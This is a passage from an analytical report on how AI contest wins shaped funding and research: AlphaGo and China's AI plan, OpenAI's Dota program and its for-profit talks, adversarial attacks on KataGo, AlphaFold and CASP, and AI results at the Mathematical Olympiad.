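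The government kept spending after the publicity faded. In 2018 it announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and a target of 5,000 specialists by 2022, but OpenGov Asia attributed that plan to investment by competing countries. With government funding, ten leading universities began offering graduate programmes in AI. South Korean authors published 68,404 papers on AI between 2010 and 2021, which placed the country 11th in the world. Without yearly figures from before and after the match, this total cannot show what the money achieved.

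### China and the "Sputnik moment"

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and venture capitalist, has called AlphaGo's win China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States into spending far more on science. According to the Computer History Museum, he argues that Lee Sedol's defeat led China to put billions of dollars into AI research. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* makes much the same claim about Ke Jie's defeat 14 months later.

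China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. Laskai estimates in *Beijing's AI Strategy* that this target was roughly 100 times the industry's size at the time.

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain the plan. In September 2016, the Fudan University news item *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reported that the science ministry had already commissioned the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draft a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The Chinese authorities also banned live coverage of Ke's match, so most of the public could not watch it.

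Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible cause. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites *New York Times* reporting that two professors who advised on China's 2017 AI plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. But Ding also dismisses as a myth the idea that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. His dates and those in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) show a more gradual change.

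| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The "Internet Plus" industrial plan calls for wider use of AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year plan for AI under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them on AI |
| September 2016 | Experts meet to plan the strategy for 2030 |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI as a 16th megaproject |
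| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national plan |

The opening lines of the three-year plan of May 2016 present it as a way of carrying out the State Council's 2015 guideline, though it looks like a reaction to the Seoul match. AI was not among the megaprojects listed that July, which suggests that any rethinking of its priority had not yet reached the people drawing up the list. AI was on the list by the following February. Because megaprojects come with substantial funding, this addition is the best evidence that AI became a higher priority in the year after AlphaGo's win.

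Other motives can explain much of the change. Pan Yunhe, a former university president who later chaired the government's AI advisory committee, made the case for a national programme in a journal article, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). He named AlphaGo as one of several recent advances, but relied mainly on the spread of the internet and sensors, the growth of data, and demand from cities and manufacturers.

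The science ministry also had its own interests. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a waning ministry that used the plan to stay relevant, and Laskai similarly saw the plan as an attempt to regain control from other agencies. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had been investing in AI for years, and when the government named them to a "national team" in November 2017, it assigned them projects they had already begun.

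AlphaGo probably helped to turn AI from one part of China's industrial policy into a national priority, and may have brought the plan forward. But China would very likely have launched a large AI programme without it. Lee's Sputnik comparison is therefore a reasonable description of how some officials felt, but it doesn't explain well why China funded AI.

### Dota 2 and the talks about a for-profit OpenAI

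On 21 July 2017 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main donor, sent his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever an article about China's plan and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." He meant turning the non-profit laboratory into a company, or adding a company to it. Three weeks later OpenAI's program beat a leading professional Dota 2 player, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the laboratory's next step.

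In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk asked for something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent" would take notice. Sutskever replied that the team could manage a "conventionally significant result" in that time, but that changing the field would be harder and riskier and would take longer.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base while seeing only part of the map. OpenAI started with a simpler game between two players but soon needed far more computing power than it had expected. On 12 June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, and that the full game would require experiments at least ten times as large. He wanted ten times as many graphics cards within two months.

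Resources therefore began to move before the win. According to a court document quoted by PC Gamer, Musk phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for more discounted computing for the Dota project, and Nadella agreed. The emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, and the fuller collection in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show how the talks about a company developed that summer.

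- 12 July: Sutskever proposes going from 600 graphics cards to 5,000 as soon as possible, and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. He estimates that AGI will need up to $10 billion of hardware.
- 13 July: Brockman reports Musk's view that a non-profit was right at first but may not be now. He and Sutskever agree.
- 20 July: Sutskever lists "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks, along with merger talks with a chip company, Cerebras.
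- 21 July: Brockman proposes becoming a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018.
- 11 August: OpenAI wins at Dota 2, and Musk asks for a meeting the next day.
- 15 September: Musk's wealth manager registers a company as the proposed new structure.
- 20 September: The talks collapse because Brockman and Sutskever fear that Musk would have absolute control.

The founders had agreed on the general direction a month before the win. Musk's "triggering event" fits these dates if he meant the win was the time to act on a plan they already had. In the weeks after it, they negotiated over shares, board seats and who would be chief executive.

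Some testimony at the 2026 trial gave the win a larger role. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, for Sutskever, discussion of a for-profit company began with the victory. That conflicts with Sutskever's email of 20 July 2017, which is better evidence than a memory almost nine years old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that Musk wanted "way more capital" immediately after the win. According to Miller (2026), Brockman said that Musk had supported a conversion especially after the win. Both men had an interest in showing that Musk had favoured the change he was suing over. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided the merits.

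Altman also told the jury that the world had reacted to the Dota win "somewhat less than I thought they should have". Within OpenAI, the win convinced people that reinforcement learning could handle a very complex task. The finding that mattered most for OpenAI's finances came before the August win and did not depend on it. Researchers training the program found that it kept improving as they added computing power.

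Brockman nevertheless expected further feats to bring in money. In private notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he considered how to raise funds as a non-profit. He hypothesized that it would be a "totally diff world" after the robot hand and the five-player game. In January 2018 he told Musk that the field had produced two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program. He described the software team's work as a mix of algorithms, public demonstrations and safety, and added that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

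His staffing plans had also changed since the previous summer.

| Date | Staff planned in July 2017 | Staff planned in January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | 120 | 100 |
| Start of 2020 | 200 | 300 |
| Start of 2021 | No figure | 900 |

The later plan was slightly smaller for the first year and much larger after that. OpenAI had won at Dota in the meantime, but it had also fallen out with Musk and begun talking to other investors, so the increase can't be attributed to the win alone.

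OpenAI changed its structure before its second Dota feat. Its five-player program lost to professional teams in August 2018. OpenAI announced a company with capped profits in March 2019, and the program beat the reigning world champions, a team called OG, that April. In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at Microsoft were still very sceptical of OpenAI's claims when it decided to invest.

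### Where self-play and search were useful again

DeepMind reused its game methods widely. In 2022 its researchers adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers behind much scientific computing. They treated each step of a calculation as a move and rewarded the program for finishing in fewer steps. For one kind of arithmetic, the program found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices using 47 multiplications, down from the 49 needed by the best previous method, which dated from 1969.

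A related program found shorter instructions for sorting small lists, and its designers added the results to a C++ standard library in 2023. DeepMind also trained MuZero to decide how many bits to use for each frame when compressing video, which cut the data needed for a sample of YouTube videos by about 4%. DeepMind later combined reinforcement learning with search to prove mathematical statements, and it moved some of its effort from Go to proteins.

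These tasks have what Hassabis said he looks for in a problem, including a clear objective and a fast way to test attempts. A program can count multiplications or check that a list is in order, but there is no such test for teaching a class or running a clinic. The game methods have therefore been useful well beyond games, but mostly on problems researchers could set up as games.

The main method OpenAI carried from Dota into its later work was proximal policy optimisation, a general training algorithm. In July 2017, before the Dota win, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used it to teach simulated figures to run and jump. OpenAI later used it for the full Dota game and for its robot hand. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped make chatbots practical. Dota showed that the algorithm worked at a very large scale, but OpenAI had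 not invented it to win that contest.

The game results also made OpenAI too confident about where progress would come from. In a June 2017 update, Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI", because equally matched opponents would always give each other the right level of challenge. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that Dota and AlphaGo had validated this path. OpenAI's best-known product, ChatGPT, instead grew out of programs trained to predict text, which were not listed among the main projects in Sutskever's update. Reinforcement learning became central again later, when laboratories applied it to language models that had already learned a great deal from text.

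DeepMind's work on the strategy game StarCraft II is a more modest example. Its program, AlphaStar, first imitated human players and then trained in a league of programs, some of which, called exploiters, were there only to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar beat two professionals by a combined ten games to none in December 2018. But it could take in all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera, and a version with a camera lost a live game the next month. By October 2019, under stricter limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. The league was a useful idea for training programs that face opponents, but the project has no practical result as clear as the sorting programs.

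AlphaGo also drew attention to reinforcement learning, but it is hard to say how many researchers took up the subject because of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, a 2017 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, shows that yearly publications in the field had been climbing since the 1990s. DeepMind's Atari program had already renewed interest by 2015, and neural networks were spreading through the rest of AI. An increase in papers after 2016 would therefore not be enough to show that the Seoul match caused it.

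### How weak players beat strong Go programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free Go program trained with methods similar to AlphaZero's and stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed unchanged during this training, unlike in ordinary self-play, while the attacker learned its mistakes by playing against it. In the version they published in 2023, the attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

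The opponent's best strategy was to let KataGo build a group of stones in a ring and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo seemed to treat the group as safe until it was too late to save it, though a decent human player would notice the danger.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The same strategy also beat other leading Go programs, though less often.

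The researchers and KataGo's developers then tried to fix the problem. In 2024 the researchers tested three defences, training a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Using a different type of neural network | 78% |

This is a serious problem for Sutskever's argument that self-play always supplies the right challenge. A program that practises against itself mostly meets positions it would create, and a strong player would rarely build the ring on purpose. AlphaStar's designers added exploiters to the league to address a similar problem. The second defence in the table is a version of the same idea, but it did not make KataGo secure.

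OpenAI had encountered this in Dota. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever wrote that opponents could beat the program by "playing weirdly". Eight days later he reported that they no longer could. After the public win in August, OpenAI let visitors to the tournament play the program, and they beat it dozens of times, some by leading its computer-controlled soldiers away from the fight.

AlphaGo's results are just as impressive after these defeats, because Lee Sedol and Ke Jie were playing to win by normal means. But a match against a champion only measures how well a program plays against strong, conventional opponents. Anyone who wants to use the same methods where people will look for weaknesses, such as in fraud detection, needs a different test.

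### The robot hand

Brockman had also expected OpenAI's robot hand to transform fundraising. In June 2017 Sutskever promised that within six months the hand would do at least one of three tricks, such as solving a Rubik's cube. A simulated hand solved the cube in July, and Sutskever expected the physical hand to do so in September.

OpenAI did not get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube until October 2019. A simulated hand is fast and never breaks, but it doesn't behave exactly like a real one. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network in a huge number of simulations that varied the size of the cube, the friction and other details, so that the real hand would seem like one more variation. The physical hand could then solve the cube 60% of the time from a position that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the time from the hardest positions, which needed 26. The network had learned only how to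 move the cube, and a conventional program worked out which faces to turn.

The demonstration attracted much attention, but OpenAI did not build its robotics research on it. In July 2017 Sutskever had predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. By July 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, said OpenAI could progress much faster in areas with plenty of data, and robots produced too little. OpenAI began hiring for robotics again in 2024.

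## Whether winning the contest served the science: protein folding

DeepMind turned to proteins soon after its Go match, and people cite the result more than any other as a milestone that served its goal. Its program AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting protein structures in 2020, and two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But biologists had at least three aims for studying protein folding, and the contest measured only the prediction of a protein's final shape, which AlphaFold has largely achieved. Researchers have learned little from it about how proteins fold, and there is no good evidence yet that it has led to more medicines.

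### Three aims under one name

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. Genes specify their order, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but that experimenters have found the shapes of less than 0.1% of them. The first aim was to fill this gap by predicting the shape from the sequence.

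The second aim was to explain how the chain reaches its folded shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. If it tried 10^13 shapes a second, it would need 10^34 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Many proteins fold in under a second, so they can't be trying shapes at random.

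The third aim was to find medicines. Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does, so knowing the shape of the place where they attach helps chemists design them. In 1989, researchers worked out the structure of an enzyme that HIV needs, and chemists used its shape to design drugs that block it. Regulators approved the first of these drugs in 1995.

### CASP and its score

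The contest is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, which the computational biologist John Moult co-founded in 1994. Every two years, experimenters tell the organisers about protein structures they are about to solve. The organisers release the sequences, and teams submit predicted shapes before the answers are public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge, and lets teams speak at its conference only if they have described their methods. CASP works much like DARPA's speech contests.

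The best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one as closely as they can. They then calculate the percentage of residues, the amino acids in the chain, that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. The predictions in this table are made up.

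| Prediction | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | GDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 77.5 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| C | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 50 |

Prediction B gets half the protein almost exactly right and the other half badly wrong, while C is roughly right everywhere. The two get the same score, although a chemist who cares about a site in the accurate half would much prefer B. CASP's assessors have long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. The score depends only on where the residues end up, so a program can get a perfect score without any account of how the chain folded.

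### From Go to proteins

Hassabis heard about the folding problem from a friend at Cambridge in the 1990s, and later came across Foldit, an online game in which amateurs fold proteins. By his account, DeepMind started work on protein folding soon after the team returned from Seoul in 2016. The first AlphaFold was competing in CASP by the summer of 2018, although some news reports date the start of the work to that year.

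Some of AlphaFold's staff had worked on Go. Hassabis, David Silver, Laurent Sifre and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote both the 2016 AlphaGo paper and the 2020 paper on the first AlphaFold. Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, had worked on simulating proteins before he joined DeepMind in 2017. The Go project gave AlphaFold 2 people and probably confidence, but not its method, since AlphaFold 2 used neither self-play nor AlphaGo's tree search.

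Moult thinks DeepMind chose the problem because it was one "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that Moult added that the company wanted to show this to itself as well as to the world. CASP had already built a test that biologists trusted, so DeepMind did not have to persuade anyone that winning meant something.

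Hill and Stein write that winning teams' average GDT scores rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind's own papers report that AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets in 2018, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020, they report, AlphaFold 2's median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

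### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of residues, and a separate procedure then bent the chain to fit them. AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure with a single neural network.

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that change together. If two residues touch and a mutation alters one, the protein may work only if the other changes to match. Positions that have changed together over millions of years are therefore probably close in the folded shape.
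3. The network keeps one table for the lined-up sequences and another for every pair of residues, and uses each to improve the other. It also compares residues in threes. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart.
4. Another part of the network places each residue in space. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.
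5. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100.

DeepMind trained the network on structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on AlphaFold's own most confident predictions for unsolved proteins. The archive holds about 130,000 unique protein structures, which at $100,000 each would cost $13 billion to replace. By contrast, one training run would cost about $80,000 in computing at 2026 prices, couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. That estimate leaves out salaries and failed attempts, but DeepMind's contribution still depended on five decades of other people's experiments.

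None of these steps imitates the movement of a real chain. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether leading prediction programs still captured something about the route a protein takes as it folds. The programs did worse than a simple rule based on features such as the length of the chain, and their intermediate shapes did not match those seen in experiments. Biologists can use AlphaFold's final shapes to test theories of folding, but the program does not supply a theory, and the contest did not reward developing one.

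### Where the predictions fall short

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and put 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins, in a free database. A year later the database held more than 200 million structures. By October 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, according to the Nobel committee.

AlphaFold's predictions are very good but not always right. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, which found that about 10% of the residues AlphaFold placed most confidently were meaningfully out of position. Paul Adams of Berkeley Lab considers the predictions very useful for comparing proteins across evolution, but he says there is "no substitute for experimental data" when designing a drug around a protein's structure.

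Many proteins also change shape as they work, whereas AlphaFold tends to give one dominant shape, as ISTA's *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold* explains. AlphaFold also has little evolutionary evidence for a protein with few known relatives. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly at CASP in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau.

CASP responded by focusing its 2026 round on cases that current programs predict poorly, such as antibodies attached to their targets, proteins that switch between shapes, and proteins from viruses. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising result.

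Moult's verdict that AlphaFold "largely solved" the prediction problem is fair for single proteins in their usual shape, which is what CASP mostly tested before 2020. Predicting those shapes was a real scientific goal, and AlphaFold met it by learning something that also applied to millions of proteins outside the contest, whereas a chess program's strength never carried over beyond the game.

### What experimenters did next

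Hill and Stein found that laboratories did not deposit fewer experimentally solved structures in the Protein Data Bank after AlphaFold's 2021 release, although it might have been expected to put the people who solve them out of work. Their count ran from 2017 to early 2024. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published these structures at about the same rate as before. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

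AlphaFold changed how researchers work in X-ray crystallography, the most common technique for determining protein structures. Their data are easier to interpret if they start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold's release, they did this about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for proteins with one. By early 2024, the gap had fallen below 10 points because an AlphaFold prediction could serve as the starting structure.

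*AI in Science*, an Innovation Growth Lab report by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), found a much larger effect on output. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. The report matched researchers with similar earlier records, but it treated citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, and it could not rule out that more productive researchers were more likely to adopt it. Hill and Stein's results make this a serious concern. If so many adopters had become almost half again as productive, the total number of structures submitted should have risen unless everyone else submitted fewer. Hill and Stein also cite a study showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

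Google DeepMind (2025) reported this finding as an increase of over 40% in users' submissions of "novel" structures, but the 45–49% figure was for all experimental structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured novelty separately.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether AlphaFold led experimenters to less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked the share of structures from groups of similar proteins nobody had studied before. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The earlier decline would have lowered the share by 4.2 points over three and a half years, so almost the whole effect depends on assuming that the decline would have continued at the same rate.

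Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins it predicts well in full, they estimate that its release increased deposits of structures in the archive by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins already there by 64%. Researchers did not solve more proteins for the first time, and the ones they did solve tended to be close relatives of known ones. Structures showing a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule became more common, while structures from new protein families and those with entirely new folds became rarer.

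Mohnen and Gans's study is better designed for this question because it follows individual proteins and allows for differences in their earlier histories. Still, AlphaFold does best on proteins with many well-studied relatives, and those proteins might have attracted more work anyway. The two studies conflict, since Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among confidently predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the loss will matter for AI too, because the next prediction programs will train on the structures experimenters deposit now.

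The evidence is clearer for biologists who use structures but don't solve them. About 8% of the roughly 547,000 proteins in Hill and Stein's sample already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. After the release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the solved ones, and the relative increase reached 35–40% by 2024. These figures compare growth rates. If papers on solved proteins went from 100 to 110 and papers on unsolved ones from 10 to 13, the relative increase would be 18%, even though the solved proteins gained more papers.

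In one case, Andrea Pauli's laboratory was studying how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, suggested that it joins two other proteins on the sperm to make this recognition possible, and experiments supported the idea. Sun and colleagues, using different data, also found that researchers gave more attention to genes without an experimental structure, and found a 29% relative increase in work on understudied human genes. The agreement between two teams using different methods is the strongest evidence that AlphaFold widened research.

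### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use AlphaFold in drug discovery. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could pay it nearly $3 billion in total. The two drugmakers paid $82.5 million of that up front, and most of the rest depended on results. Isomorphic raised $600 million from investors in March 2025.

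That business soon affected what other scientists could use. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in May 2024, predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code with its paper but withheld AlphaFold 3's. Researchers could use a website instead, but it limited daily predictions and didn't let them test most drug molecules of their own. More than 1,000 people signed a letter objecting that nobody could properly check or build on the work. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's commercial interests.

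DeepMind released the code in November 2024 and let academics request the trained network for non-commercial use. By then several groups were building open alternatives. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2, an open-source program from outside DeepMind, had since produced an atlas larger than AlphaFold's database.

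The dispute shows that two of the aims can conflict. Free access helped AlphaFold 2 spread through biology, but a company that expects to sell medicines has a reason to keep its best tools from competitors.

The benefit to the search for medicines is less clear. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs attach to particular proteins, an early step in drug discovery. They found no shift towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed, though the estimate is noisy and companies keep many of their tests secret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who adopted AlphaFold 2 saw no such increase in clinical citations, and such citations don't show that the research led to a treatment.

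Drug developers need more than a protein's structure. They must first establish that the protein contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals, and later show that a drug is safe and works in people. The process typically takes 10 to 15 years, so the lack of an approved AlphaFold drug by 2026 is weak evidence against AlphaFold's usefulness. However, Isomorphic's own schedule has slipped. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have its drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, and a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026.

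### After the win

DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. iFeng's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that most of the original authors moved to other teams over the previous year. Some went to Isomorphic, and others to fusion, genomics or projects built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether. Jumper had moved to an internal team trying to catch up with rivals in AI programming before announcing in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic.

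Kohli said DeepMind had spent nine years organising projects around major scientific problems with clear goals, but had since changed its strategy. DeepMind now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that can assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Such systems still rely on the public data that AlphaFold used. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that leading AI coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they could not.

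The break-up did not surprise Moult. "They did it," he said of DeepMind. "What's the next mission?" The loss to biology may be small, because the database and prediction server remain available and other groups are working on the unsolved problems. But DeepMind moved these researchers while proteins that change shape and drug binding were still difficult to predict. It had committed to a problem that it could show it had solved, and few problems in biology are like that.

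Other fields have copied the contest. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which programs predict how a cell responds to genetic changes. One organiser said in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that the institute wanted to bring the kind of progress seen in CASP to simulated cells.

CASP ran short of money. Its main grant from the US National Institutes of Health provided $638,990 in the 2024 fiscal year, about the cost of six experimental structures. The funding period ended on 31 May 2025, according to the NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Greener (2025), a researcher in the field, wrote in October that Google had given the contest a reprieve.

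The 2026 round went ahead with more than 100 research centres, and its conference opened in Rome on 30 November. CASP's website still lists the old federal sponsor, but that does not show that public funding has resumed. Google's support creates a conflict of interest, since CASP judges programs derived from Google's own. There is no sign so far that Google's support has made the test easier, and the 2026 categories were chosen to expose the weaknesses of AlphaFold and its successors.

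## How Olympiad mathematics became a target for AI laboratories

CASP scores predictions of protein structures that biologists want to know anyway. But the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, sets problems that its organisers have already solved, so an AI system that solves one adds nothing to mathematics. The laboratory gains only publicity and methods that may be useful for other problems.

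### Six problems, new every year

The Olympiad began in 1959. Contestants, who must be under 20, get three problems on each of two days and 4.5 hours a day to solve them. They must write full proofs, and each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about half the contestants receive medals and about 8% receive gold.

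Most people understand what a gold medal means, and many winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, once competed in the Olympiad. The problems are also new, so a program can't have memorised the answers. A bulletin from the Facultad de Ciencias at UNAM, a Mexican university, reports that participating countries proposed 250 problems for 2025 and that the adults who run the contest are unpaid. AI laboratories therefore get a new, very hard exam each year, written by volunteers.

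The third attraction is that experts can agree on how to mark the answers. Alex Wei, who led OpenAI's attempt, told Scientific American that mathematics was a good testing ground because it is fairly objective, whereas readers will disagree about a poem (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025).

### From the Grand Challenge to perfect scores

In 2019 a group of researchers proposed the *IMO Grand Challenge*, to build an AI that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To avoid arguments over marking, they wanted the program to receive problems and write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The computer had to be able to check each proof within ten minutes. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets created the $10 million AIMO Prize fund, which reserved $5 million for the first openly shared program to reach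 gold-medal standard.

| Year | System | Score | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two prominent mathematicians, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO markers |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |

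The 2024 score was one point short of gold. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and that the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. The systems solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

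A year later both laboratories' models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five problems and scored exactly the minimum for gold. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* reported a third gold-level result, with computer-checked proofs.

Those scores were less informative than they looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any problem an AI system had solved. Only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on the sixth problem. A slightly different set of problems could have given the same models a silver-level score.

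The score also depends on how much computing a laboratory uses. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that models often write several solutions and submit the best. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and can always recognise a correct proof, ten independent attempts raise its chance to 97%. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods or the amount of computing behind the 2025 results.

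In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants took the exam, and that seven of the 666 contestants also scored 42. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) quotes Dolinar confirming Huawei's score.

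The two winners were different kinds of system. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei entered a system optimised for competitions that could use tools for algebra and drawing figures. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that Xiaohongshu's entry was the lightest of three language models in one family. Deedy Das, an investor, said that four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored the full 42 when he gave them the problems. Two years after the first silver-level score, contest scores could no longer distinguish between the best models.

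### Training on a reward that a program can check

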